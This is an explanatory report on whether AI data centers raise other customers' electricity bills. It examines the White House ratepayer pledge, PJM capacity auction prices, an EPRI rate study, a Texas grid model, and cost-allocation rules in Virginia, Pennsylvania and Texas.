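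1. Build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost, adding extra capacity for the public where possible.
2. Pay for all the new lines and grid upgrades that the companies' data centers require.
3. Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the new plants and lines whether or not the data centers use the power.
4. Hire and train local workers.
5. Coordinate with grid operators and, "whenever possible", make backup generators available during shortages.

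The third commitment resembles a minimum demand charge, but the pledge has no minimum share, contract length, exit fee or collateral. It also does not commit the companies to reduce their computing during a shortage. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs, but neither the pledge nor the proclamation sets a penalty if those needs do raise costs.

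The pledge is nonbinding, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) reports that the pledge contains no specific new policies and leaves much of the work to state and local regulators. A commitment becomes enforceable only when a company signs a contract containing it or a regulator puts it in a tariff.

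By late July, at least 187 companies had signed the White House's pledge, among them 27 developers of data centers and 55 utilities, and so had 23 governors. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that Congress was also working on legislation to stop large data centers from shifting their grid costs to other customers.

Some of the original signers have taken steps that fit the pledge. In March, Meta agreed with Entergy on seven more gas plants, and in April, Oracle announced the fuel cells for Project Jupiter. According to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), xAI promised at the signing to develop 1.2 gigawatts as its supercomputer's main power source and to do the same for every additional data center. By mid-2026 xAI had about 1.5 gigawatts of turbines operating near Memphis, but it had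 begun installing generators there in 2024, before the pledge.

These projects are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything, because the companies had strong reasons to secure power anyway. The pledge also does not require signers to report their new demand and supply, so the public cannot easily check whether the two match.

#### Separate promises by AI companies

Microsoft had made a more specific promise in January. It said it would ask utilities and commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and would keep paying for the transmission and substation improvements they need. In *Stargate Community*, OpenAI promises to fund the added generation and grid upgrades that its load requires, and to work with utilities on ways to reduce its campuses' consumption when the grid is under stress. According to Bisnow, OpenAI says it and its partners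 are underwriting all the infrastructure investment required in Wisconsin. Anthropic has made a similar promise to pay for grid upgrades.

Leasing complicates these promises. Microsoft's promise covers data centers it builds, owns and operates, but the company also rents computing capacity from others, including $17.4 billion worth from Nebius at a site in New Jersey. OpenAI and Anthropic have leased sites with more than 10 gigawatts of planned behind-the-meter power. When the landlord of a leased site is the utility's customer, the AI company's promise protects other customers only if the landlord's contract with the utility contains the same terms.

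### The objections to self-supply

On-site power usually costs more than power from a large utility plant because small engines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour and a site without a grid connection needs spare units in case some fail. Developers reply that they bear this cost themselves and that it is small compared with the revenue from opening sooner. From the standpoint of other electricity customers, this is a good answer as long as the developers do not later ask a utility to buy their generators at an inflated price.

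Developers do not pay for the pollution from on-site power plants. In Sterling, Virginia, eight gas turbines run at all hours beside a Vantage data center, and some residents live within a few hundred feet of them. Ohio can approve on-site plants within 45 days without public notice or a hearing. Fuel cells could partly solve this problem because they emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines. But Bloom Energy, the main manufacturer, was producing only 1 gigawatt of fuel cells a year in mid-2026, and those that run on natural gas still emit carbon dioxide.

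A data center that generates its own power from gas still buys fuel in the same market as utilities, which usually pass the cost to their customers. Many of those customers also heat their homes with gas.

Gas turbine orders reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). S&P Global's analysts attributed the surge to American data centers and expected it to raise gas and power prices.

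Developers reply that on-site plants keep them from competing with households for grid power, Argus Media reports. A utility would probably also burn gas to serve the same data centers. When the model used by Johnson and colleagues could build new capacity, most of what it added beyond 50 gigawatts of new load was gas-fired. On-site generation therefore puts extra pressure on gas prices mainly because the equipment is less efficient and because some projects would not have gone ahead if they had to wait for the grid.

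A data center that stays off the grid pays nothing toward shared wires, so other customers keep paying the share of existing costs it would have covered, about $62 million a year in the earlier Atlantic City Electric example. But if connecting it would have required expensive new lines whose cost was spread across all customers, the others may be better off without it. This objection to self-supply is therefore strongest where the grid has spare capacity, which is also where developers have the least reason to stay off it.

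Backup power is harder to price. Suppose a 500 MW campus normally runs on its own generators but keeps a grid connection in case they fail, and the utility charges $20 per kilowatt per month. If the generators fail in one month and the campus draws its full 500 MW, an ordinary demand charge brings in only $10 million for the year, even though the utility has to keep the same capacity ready in the other 11 months. With a minimum charge of 80 percent of contract demand, the campus would pay $98 million.

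The campus could avoid most of that charge by reserving less backup or accepting interruptible service. Interruptible backup costs other customers little, but it may be unavailable when the campus needs it most, for example if a heat wave or gas shortage both disables its generators and strains the grid.

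## Whether data centers have raised other customers' bills

Data centers probably did not raise the average American household's electricity rate through 2024, and they may have lowered it slightly. Since then, however, they have added billions of dollars a year to the cost of generating capacity in PJM, and other customers pay much of that. The main reason for the difference is that most of the country had spare power plants in the earlier period, while PJM no longer has enough to meet its own reliability target.

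### Household rates through 2024

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect on retail rates. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that gets much of its funding from utilities. The paper begins with the national trend. From 2021 to 2024, electricity use grew by 1.5 percent a year and the average price by 5.2 percent, slightly less than core inflation, which gives little reason to suspect data centers.

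Electricity price increases varied a lot by state. A 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Watten and colleagues cite, found that the largest increases were in the Northeast and on the West Coast, and that states with growing demand tended to have below-average increases. California added few data centers for its size, but its average price rose by nearly 40 percent, largely because of wildfire costs. In Virginia, data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity, yet rates rose about as much as the average.

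A pattern like this cannot show how data centers affected prices. Developers look for places where power is likely to stay cheap, so data centers and low prices would appear together even if data centers had no effect on prices. The bias could also run the other way, because developers want a fast connection and the utilities that can provide one may have spent heavily on their grids.

Watten and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, a variable that influenced where data centers went but had no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state, because fiber-optic cables usually follow those highways and data centers cluster near the cables.

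The researchers first predicted each state's data center capacity from its planned highway length, population, economic output and household electricity sales. They then used the predicted capacity, instead of the actual capacity, to explain what households paid:

log of household revenue = β × log of data center capacity + effects of household sales, population, output, region and year

(The study uses a function that behaves like a logarithm but also works for states with no data centers.) Because the equation holds household sales constant, β is roughly the percentage change in the average household price for each 1 percent increase in data center capacity. The equation also leaves out what data centers pay, so their lower rates cannot pull the average down.

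| Estimate | β | 95% interval | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, 2015–2024 | −0.035 | −0.121 to −0.014 | 7.87 |
| Instrument, 2019–2024 | −0.017 | −0.034 to −0.006 | 21.64 |
| Instrument, year-to-year changes | 0.000 | −0.002 to 0.002 | 96.90 |

The researchers prefer the estimate in the first row, which implies that 10 percent more data center capacity lowers household prices by about 0.4 percent. They calculate that capacity growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6 percent. That figure is probably too high, because they used the estimate for the whole decade, and the estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large.

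The F statistic measures how well planned highway length predicts data center capacity. Economists usually want it to be at least 10, because with a weaker instrument even a small flaw can badly distort the result. Watten and colleagues used confidence intervals that remain valid when the instrument is weak, and the one for their preferred estimate excludes zero. But these intervals don't correct for bias if highway length is related to electricity prices other than through data center capacity.

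The 1947 highway plan is the same in every year of the data, so the researchers could not compare each state with its own past and had to compare different states in the same region. States with a lot of planned highway per person tend to be large and thinly settled, and some may have cheap power for reasons unrelated to data centers.

The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. Correcting for developers' search for cheap power made the link between data centers and low prices more than ten times as strong as in an ordinary regression with the same regional controls. If that search had been the main source of bias, the correction should have weakened the link.

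The estimate based on year-to-year changes has by far the strongest first stage, and it shows no effect. Watten and colleagues interpret this to mean that the savings take time to appear. That is plausible, since utilities do not file a rate case every year, but the estimate would also show no effect if there were no savings.

The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a general increase in household rates through 2024, and weaker evidence of a decrease. A separate comparison within states also supports this: a 10 percent increase in electricity sales to businesses and factories was associated with a decrease of about 1 percent in household rates. If households were widely subsidizing large customers, their rates would tend to rise instead, although businesses may also have expanded where rates were already falling.

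The researchers could not establish whether data centers raise prices in neighboring states, because the F statistic for that test was 0.6, which is far too low. The effect on neighboring states is the most important one in PJM, where a single auction sets the price of capacity for customers in 13 states.

### Why growth could lower rates

Watten and colleagues explain the decrease with utilities' fixed-cost argument that growth lowers the average price as long as supplying another kilowatt-hour costs less than the current average price. From 2014 to 2016, wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the average retail rate there was above 10 cents. Much of the difference was the fixed cost of plants and wires, which a new customer could help pay.

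They argue that this can hold even when a utility has to build a new plant. An efficient gas plant normally has a fixed cost of about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the recent shortage has raised the capital cost by about 60 percent. With a 15 percent reserve margin, the fixed cost comes to a little under 4 cents, and the total cost of power from a new plant would be just under 8 cents.

But this compares the cost of new supply with the average rate across all customers, and that average can fall while other customers pay more, as in an earlier example. The argument therefore also needs evidence about what data centers pay, such as E3's revenue studies.

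The researchers also warn that more expensive new supply could reverse their result. They cite shortages of turbines and transformers, import tariffs on solar panels, and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. Building for data centers that never get built could have the same effect.

Their estimate leaves out any effect on the national price of natural gas. They expected this effect to be small, because generating power for data centers used only about 2 percent of US gas in 2024, and exports tied the American price to world markets. But they note that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 has pushed American gas exports to their physical limit. Domestic demand now has more influence on the domestic price.

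### PJM's capacity prices since 2024

The EPRI data end in 2024, just before capacity in PJM became much more expensive. PJM's delivery years run from June through May, so customers began paying the first of the high prices below in June 2025. The prices, charges and reserve margins come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total charges | Amount due to data centers | Reserve margin (target) |
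|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | 14.7% (20.0%) |

The estimates for data centers come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. It compares each auction's actual charges with what they would have been if PJM's demand forecast had included no data centers, existing or planned. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total difference at $29.4 billion over the four auctions, or 46 percent of all capacity charges.

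The price could rise so quickly because the capacity surplus had almost disappeared. Generators and customers willing to cut their use offered about 8,500 MW more than PJM bought in the 2024/25 auction, but only about 1,000 MW more in the next one.

A home that accounts for 3 kilowatts of the capacity PJM buys would pay about $2.60 a month for it at the 2024/25 price and about $30 at the 2028/29 price. If data centers are responsible for 38 percent of the $30, they add about $11 a month to the home's bill. An energy company executive quoted by Utility Dive expects the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

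The $11 is an upper estimate, partly because the monitor's total includes what data centers pay for their own capacity. In the earlier hypothetical market, where a data center raised the price from $100 to $110, this method would attribute $1.11 million a day to the data center, although it pays $110,000 of that itself. PJM also points out that customers whose utilities own power plants or have signed long-term contracts are not exposed to the full auction price, so many households pay less than that price suggests.

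In a study for the Data Center Coalition, E3 estimated that growth in forecast demand added $121 per megawatt per day to the 2025/26 price, which works out to about $6 billion. The market monitor's estimate was $9.3 billion. Much of the gap is probably due to scope, since E3 considered only the latest increase in the forecast, while the monitor considered all data centers. The industry-funded estimate and the monitor's both put the effect in that auction at several billion dollars.

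#### What the price cap hides

The fall in the monitor's percentages from one auction to the next does not mean that data centers have become less important. PJM has capped the price since the 2026/27 auction, under an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and the last two auctions cleared at the cap. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand from data centers cannot raise it and only deepens the shortage.

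In PJM's simulations of the auctions without the cap, the price would have been $389 for 2026/27, $530 for 2027/28 and $555 for 2028/29 ($777 in the Chicago area). Total charges for 2028/29 would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions, according to Utility Dive.

The price cap had almost no effect on supply in the 2028/29 auction. Without it, PJM would have bought only 77 MW more. PJM warns that a price cap can discourage investment in new plants, but any resulting reduction in supply would come later.

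High prices have so far attracted little new supply. New plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW in the latest auction, which left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. One reason is that PJM held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which gave developers less time to build. PJM (2025) reported that more than 46,000 MW of projects it had approved were still unbuilt, citing permits, supply chains and project costs. A New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), adds that investors are wary because they cannot tell how many data centers will come or how PJM will change its rules.

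#### Whether PJM's own rules are to blame

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM for the higher bills. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy forecasts and data. The firm spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027.

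PJM changed how it calculates each resource's contribution to reliability beginning with the 2025/26 auction, when the price jumped. For example, the demand response (customers' agreements to cut their use) offered in the auction fell by 14 percent, but the capacity PJM credited to it fell by 40 percent. PJM expresses its capacity requirement in the same credited units, so these figures alone do not show how much the new method raised the price.

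Both explanations can be right. When supply is this tight, removing either the data centers or the modeling errors could have prevented much of the same increase, so the two estimates should not be added together, and neither disproves the other.

### Why a forecast is enough to raise the price

PJM bases the demand curve for each auction on a forecast, so a higher forecast shifts the curve toward a larger purchase. When few plants are left to meet the extra demand, the price rises whether or not the data centers ever open. According to Utility Dive, data centers that did not exist yet accounted for about $6.2 billion of the monitor's $6.5 billion estimate for the 2027/28 auction. If some of them never open, PJM will still have bought the capacity, and fewer customers will share the bill.

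Even an accurate forecast can raise prices, because data centers take less time to build than the power plants needed to supply them. If the forecast is too high, customers pay for capacity that nobody needs. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the monitor believes that requiring new data centers to bring their own generation would largely remove this risk, although data centers already on the grid would still affect the price.

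Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM in November to postpone its next auction until it removes data centers from the forecast. Advocates from Maryland and four other states have since taken the request to FERC (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). PJM wants to hold the auction on 9 December as planned, arguing that a delay would be disruptive and that the price cap already protects customers.

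That auction covers 2029/30, for which PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, a price cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91. If PJM bought as much capacity as it did in the last auction, the difference between the cap and the floor would be worth about $7.9 billion. The advocates' claim that billions of dollars are at stake is therefore reasonable, but the floor limits how much customers could save.

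### What a large-load tariff leaves unchanged

A large-load tariff does not change the price other customers pay for capacity in PJM's auction. Even if a data center under Dominion's GS-5 tariff paid every minimum charge for 14 years, a household in Maryland would still pay the higher capacity price.

In principle, a tariff could make the data center compensate the other customers, but the payments would be very large. In the earlier hypothetical market, the data center would owe them $1 million a day, about nine times its own capacity charge of $110,000. The money would also have to reach customers throughout PJM, and no state commission has authority over rates in all 13 PJM states.

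A tariff can help indirectly, because deposits and minimum charges discourage developers from reserving power for speculative projects. If utilities then report less future demand to PJM, the auction price may fall. This works only if PJM relies on signed contracts for its forecast, as the Virginia commission did when it reduced Dominion's forecast of data center spending.

Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, believes technology companies cannot keep their promise to protect other customers under PJM's current rules. He thinks the only solution is to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction. He adds that data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, which the $29.4 billion does not include. The article also reports that wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in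 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, though data centers did not cause all of the increase.

### A model of Texas in 2030

Texas has no capacity auction, but data centers can still raise the price of power there. Researchers at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory, modeled what would happen if developers built all 371 of the Texas projects in the study's data by 2030 (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*). Together the projects would need 38.9 gigawatts and run at about 90 percent of capacity.

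The researchers placed each project at the nearest of 182 nodes on a simplified map of the ERCOT grid. They then used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of new gas plants, solar, wind, batteries and transmission lines, and to determine which plants would run in each three-hour period from May through October. They ran the model with and without the data centers and used the difference in the average wholesale price to calculate the first part of the cost to households.

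For the second part, they used a more detailed artificial grid broadly resembling the Texas network. They removed one line or transformer at a time, checked which others would overload, and priced the upgrades that the data centers made necessary. The upgrades cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year over 40 years at 8 percent interest. They split the annual cost among customers according to demand at the four summer peaks, much as Texas does now. Data centers would pay about $0.8 billion a year under this method.

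| Case, with 2023 weather | Wholesale price | Transmission | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.12 cents/kWh | 0.52 cents | 1.64 cents |
| New gas plants also beside data centers | 0.46 cents | 0.45 cents | 0.92 cents |
| First case, but data centers pay no share of transmission | 1.12 cents | 0.75 cents | 1.87 cents |

In the first case, a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $16 more a month during the summer. Wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase. Even if a tariff made data centers pay for every transmission upgrade, households would pay 1.12 cents more per kilowatt-hour.

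Gas plants beside the data centers help mainly by lowering the wholesale price, because less power has to travel over crowded lines. The benefit depends on what those plants cost. If they cost 50 percent more than plants elsewhere, the modeled grid adds almost as many transmission lines as in the first case.

The result also depends on the weather. When the researchers repeated the first case with demand, wind and sunshine from each year from 2019 through 2023, the total increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. How shortages are treated matters even more. When the researchers included the extra payments ERCOT makes when reserves run low, the wholesale part alone was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather and 2.34 to 2.89 cents with weather from the other four years. The headline figure of 1.64 cents uses 2023 weather, so it is a less cautious estimate than it looks.

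If only a quarter of the announced data center load is built, the wholesale price still rises by 0.67 cents, 60 percent of the increase if all of it is built. One reason is that once a market needs new plants, prices have to rise enough to pay for them, whether it needs a few or many.

Zhou and colleagues describe their results as modeled impacts under specific assumptions, not forecasts of household bills. Developers are unlikely to build every announced project, and some of those built will have their own generators, which the model leaves out. The model also excludes winter and assumes that planners know future demand exactly.

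The transmission estimate is especially uncertain. Upgrades came to $2.7 billion a year on the detailed grid, while new lines came to only $0.14 billion on the simplified map. The wholesale price estimate does not account for the more expensive upgrades, which could remove part of the price increase if they relieved congestion.

Some of the assumptions make the increase look too small. The wholesale figure of 1.12 cents is for a customer whose use never changes. Giving more weight to the hours when existing customers use the most electricity raises it to 1.53 cents. Households may not pay the increase immediately, because many Texans have fixed-price contracts and their retailers bear the higher cost until those contracts end.

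### Why the findings differ

The three main pieces of evidence cover different periods, places and parts of the bill.

| Source | Period and place | Costs included | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024, 48 states | Everything in household rates | No increase, and possibly a small decrease |
| Monitoring Analytics | 2025–2029, PJM | Generating capacity | At most about $11 a month in 2028/29 for the home in the example |
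| Zhou and colleagues | Summer 2030, Texas | Wholesale energy and transmission | 1.28 to 2.26 cents more per kWh |

The EPRI paper's appendix contains a formula that explains much of the difference. It gives the added cost when a large new load raises prices in a competitive market and customers have no long-term contracts:

added cost = new demand × (old energy price + old capacity price) + existing demand × (rise in energy price + rise in capacity price)

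A new data center's effect on total electricity spending has two parts. The first is the cost of supplying the data center at the old prices. The second is the extra amount that everyone else pays for electricity they were already using, which goes to the owners of existing power plants. When supply is plentiful, the second part is close to zero, and a new customer that helps pay for the wires can lower other customers' rates. When supply is short, the second part can be much larger than the first.

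A hypothetical example shows how the two effects offset each other. Existing customers use 100 terawatt-hours a year and pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, half for power and half for wires. A data center adds 10 terawatt-hours and contributes 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $200 million, toward the existing wires. If the price of power stays the same, existing customers' rate falls to 9.8 cents. If the data center raises the price of power from 5 to 5.5 cents, their rate becomes 10.3 cents. They pay more than before if the price of power rises by more than 4 percent.

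In PJM, data centers have raised capacity charges by much more than they pay toward transmission. At Atlantic City Electric's current rate, a 100 MW data center pays about $8.6 million a year toward transmission. E3 estimates that the same amount of new demand added $210 million a year to capacity charges in the 2025/26 auction, which was unusually tight.

Customers of a utility that owns its power plants face much less of this risk, because regulators base the price of power from existing plants on what those plants cost to build and run. New data centers in Louisiana or Georgia do not raise that price. They can still raise other customers' rates if the commission spreads the cost of new plants across all customers, or if a data center leaves before it has paid for them. A large-load tariff can address both problems, so it is likely to protect customers better in these states than in PJM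 or Texas, where much of the increase comes through the wholesale market.

Virginia falls in between, because Dominion's customers pay only part of any increase in PJM's market prices. This partial exposure is consistent with both the state's ordinary rate increases through 2024 and JLARC's warning of higher bills once the state needs many new power plants.

Repeating the EPRI study with data from 2025 and 2026 would probably not settle the question. The method compares states within a region, and most PJM states now pay the same capacity price whether or not they have data centers. Households in Delaware and Maryland could both be paying more because of data centers in Virginia, but comparing them would show no effect.

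## How regulators have divided the costs

Regulators have had to set rates while the effect of data centers on other customers' bills is still disputed. Virginia plans to charge data centers directly for the lines that connect them, while Texas has relaxed the terms it first proposed. FERC has told all grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend or rewrite their rules for large loads, but has not yet decided what most of the new rules will be.

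### Virginia's order on transmission costs

On 31 July 2026, the Virginia State Corporation Commission made two decisions about who pays for Dominion's transmission network. One changed how Dominion divides the network's costs among customer classes, and the other will make new data centers pay in advance for part of their connections. Both were part of the yearly update of Rider T1, the charge on Dominion's bills that recovers transmission costs. Dominion wanted to collect about $1.5 billion through the rider.

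The update is usually routine, but this time Governor Abigail Spanberger's administration publicly pressed the commission to act, and the commission received more than 360 public comments. At a hearing in July, Andrew Major, an attorney for the commission, said there was "a glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large loads whichever allocation method the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). His remark helps explain why the commission did more than adjust the method.

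#### Dividing the cost of the network

Dominion had proposed a new allocation factor based on 12 coincident peaks (12CP), which measures each class's share of demand at the system's peak in every month. Texas's 4CP method does the same for four summer months. Under these formulas, a class that reserves a lot of power but draws little of it gets a small share of the cost, even if the utility built for the full reservation.

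The commission approved an amended version that corrects for this by accounting for forecast growth in large loads and for GS-5's minimum wires charge, which is based on 85 percent of contract demand. A large customer that draws less than 85 percent of what it reserved therefore adds more to its class's share than its actual use would.

Suppose data centers have reserved 5,000 MW but draw an average of 3,500 MW at the monthly peaks, and all other customers draw 15,000 MW. By actual use, data centers account for 19 percent of demand. If the utility instead counts 85 percent of their reservation, or 4,250 MW, their share rises to 22 percent. If the utility has $1.5 billion a year in costs to divide, the change shifts about $47 million of those costs from other customers to data centers.

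The amended method reduced the planned increase for a typical home from $2.90 a month to $0.94, Utility Dive reports. The minimum demand adjustment lowered the residential class's allocation factor by at most 2.84 percent and raised the factor for GS-4, an existing class for large customers on high-voltage lines, by up to 4.33 percent. The small change in the residential factor cut the increase by two thirds because the increase was small compared with the total that households pay for transmission.

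Using a forecast also helps prevent the undercharging that E3 had warned about when data centers grow quickly. But if the forecast growth doesn't arrive, the existing data centers will pay too much, because their share of network costs was calculated as if there would be more of them.

#### Paying for a connection in advance

The second decision covers "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that link a data center to the bulk transmission network. Dominion has spread the cost of these facilities across all customers, so households would have paid about half of the $23 million project it proposed for a single data center in 2024.

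The commission ordered Dominion to write a policy under which a new or expanding large load makes a mandatory contribution in aid of construction if it is the "but-for" cause of such a facility, meaning that Dominion would not have built it otherwise. TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* describes how Dominion has to calculate the payment:

payment = cost of the connection − expected revenue from the customer's transmission charges

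The subtraction keeps the data center from paying for the same equipment twice, once in advance and again through its monthly bill. But it could also reduce the advance payment to little or nothing. A 300 MW data center paying Atlantic City Electric's transmission rate would owe about $26 million a year. If its connection cost $100 million, it would pay about $49 million in advance under a policy that subtracted two years of revenue, and nothing under one that subtracted four.

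In the second case, the data center's transmission charges for the first four years would cover only its own connection, not the lines it shares with other customers. How much the order protects those customers therefore depends on details the commission left for a later case. Dominion had 90 days, until 29 October, to file the policy, and still had to work out with the commission's staff exactly how to define the facilities.

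Spanberger said the order makes data centers pay "the full cost" of the transmission infrastructure they require and will save Virginians hundreds of millions of dollars. "The full cost" is too broad, because the order settles only who pays for direct connections. The savings are plausible given how much Dominion plans to build, but the governor's office published no calculation.

#### Who objected

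Amazon opposed a mandatory payment. It preferred to let each developer choose whether to fund its own lines and substations in exchange for quicker access to the grid, according to Aton (2026) in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. Google also wanted the payments to be voluntary. A developer would volunteer only if the time it saved was worth more than the payment, so customers in general would have kept paying for every other connection.

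Dominion recalculated its allocation formula to charge data centers more, but it joined the technology companies in asking the commission to see how GS-5 worked before making further changes. The request was reasonable because GS-5 does not take effect until January 2027. But GS-5 mainly protects other customers when a data center leaves early or uses less power than it reserved. It does not stop Dominion from pooling the cost of a line that serves one data center for decades.

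Microsoft kept open the option of a legal challenge, which it had until November to file (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft 'preserving its ability' to challenge data center transmission costs decision*). In January, the company had promised to keep paying for the transmission and substation improvements its data centers need. Reserving the right to appeal is consistent with that promise, but it suggests Microsoft wants a say in how regulators define those improvements.

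Environmental and consumer groups wanted the order to go further. The governor's deputy chief energy officer, Louise White, had also asked the commission to assign data centers the cost of any network upgrade that Dominion would not have needed without them, according to States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). That would have covered upgrades far from the data centers.

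The commission agreed that charging only for direct connections might leave the public paying for upgrades elsewhere on the grid, but it said that assigning those upgrades required "a more deliberate approach". A substation beside a data center has one obvious cause, but a regional line may relieve an overload that several data centers and some ordinary growth created together. A but-for test, which attributes an upgrade to a customer only if the upgrade would be unnecessary without that customer, works poorly for such a line. If any one of ten data centers could cancel without making the line unnecessary, the test attributes the line to none of them, even though it would be unnecessary without all ten.

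One alternative under consideration is to charge the whole GS-5 class for such lines, which would avoid tracing each line to a single customer. The commission named the Valley Link line as a possible example. It would run 115 miles from Lynchburg to Culpeper and carry more power toward Northern Virginia, where most of the state's data centers are.

The order also does not change past decisions. Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026) says that all customers will continue to pay for lines the commission has already approved, and that the order covers neither Dominion's planned gas plants nor the higher price of capacity in PJM. The council took part in the case and campaigns for a pause on new data centers.

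On transmission, the commission largely accepted the consumer advocates' view that pooling lets data centers shift costs to others. It rejected their broader remedies for now, saying it wanted the allocation to large loads to be fair "but not excessive".

### Pennsylvania's model tariff

Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission proposed a statewide model tariff in November 2025. The model is a template that affects a data center only after a utility files its own version and the commission approves it. A utility may have reasons to leave out the terms its customers dislike.

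The commission cited broad agreement among utilities, developers and consumer groups that whoever causes a cost should pay it. That principle doesn't determine who caused a particular cost. In Virginia, Amazon and the Piedmont Environmental Council could both endorse it while disagreeing about which power lines Amazon had made necessary.

The Pennsylvania model requires customers to provide enough financial security to cover the network upgrades they need, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center. Security works differently from Virginia's advance payment. If a data center needs $100 million of upgrades and cancels after the utility has built them, the utility can draw on the security. If the data center opens and pays its bills, the utility normally returns the security, and the upgrades may still go into general rates. The model therefore protects other customers well if a project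 fails, but much less if it succeeds and costs more to serve than it pays.

The contract terms are fairly light. The minimum term is five years, compared with 14 years under GS-5 and a median of 12 in recent proposals elsewhere. The default load ramp lasts three to five years, so if the ramp counts toward the term, a data center might spend little time at full load before it was free to leave. After the initial term, a customer can reduce its load by up to 20 percent with enough notice.

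Utilities argue that data centers lower rates by sharing fixed costs, and short contracts fit that argument because they make the state more attractive to developers. The model also draws on the argument for self-supply by lowering charges for customers that generate their own power, accept interruptions, or use spare capacity at an existing grid connection.

Governor Josh Shapiro addressed self-supply more directly in an executive order on 18 August 2026. According to Dorsey's *August 2026 Energy Law Month in Review* (2026), the order creates a faster environmental permitting process for data centers above 25 MW. To qualify, a data center must secure new energy and capacity that PJM can deliver to its area, get a growing percentage of its energy from clean plants in Pennsylvania that can run on demand, and show through contracts or tariffs that it will pay all the utility costs its project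 creates.

The August order removed data centers from the state's existing fast-track permit program and barred state agencies from signing confidentiality agreements with their developers. A developer can still build without meeting the conditions, so the effect of the conditions depends on how much the developer values a faster permit. Saving a few months may be worth a great deal for a campus that could earn $10 million or more a year per megawatt.

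### Texas's rules for joining the queue

Texas has a different problem from Virginia's, because so many projects have asked for power that nobody knows which are real. In August 2026, ERCOT's interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting to be studied and connected to the grid, reached 474 gigawatts, nearly six times the market's peak demand in 2024. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited the list.

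A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, is meant to make load forecasts more credible and to allocate transmission costs properly. To implement it, the state's utility commission proposed connection standards in March 2026 that included a non-refundable fee. According to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, the version the commission adopted on 18 September dropped the fee and gave projects more time to meet their energization milestones, the deadlines for starting to take power.

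Speculative applications cost developers much more when the deposit is non-refundable. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW site and applies at five, with a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million per site. If the deposits are non-refundable, the four abandoned applications cost the developer $100 million. If the utility returns the money after two years, the developer loses only the cost of financing it, about $16 million at 8 percent a year. A refundable deposit can still screen out developers who cannot raise the money, but it does little to discourage a well-funded company from applying in several places.

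Longer deadlines help serious developers too. Turbines and transformers can arrive late through no fault of the developer, and under a strict milestone the project would lose its place in the queue. But a project that keeps its place for longer keeps other projects waiting and makes ERCOT's forecast less reliable.

Texas has no capacity auction, so an inflated forecast does not raise household bills there as directly as it does in PJM. The main risk is that utilities build transmission for data centers that never come and other customers pay for it. The September rules therefore favor developers and leave other customers with more of that risk than the March proposal would have. The governor's audit favors other customers, though it may only remove projects that would have failed anyway.

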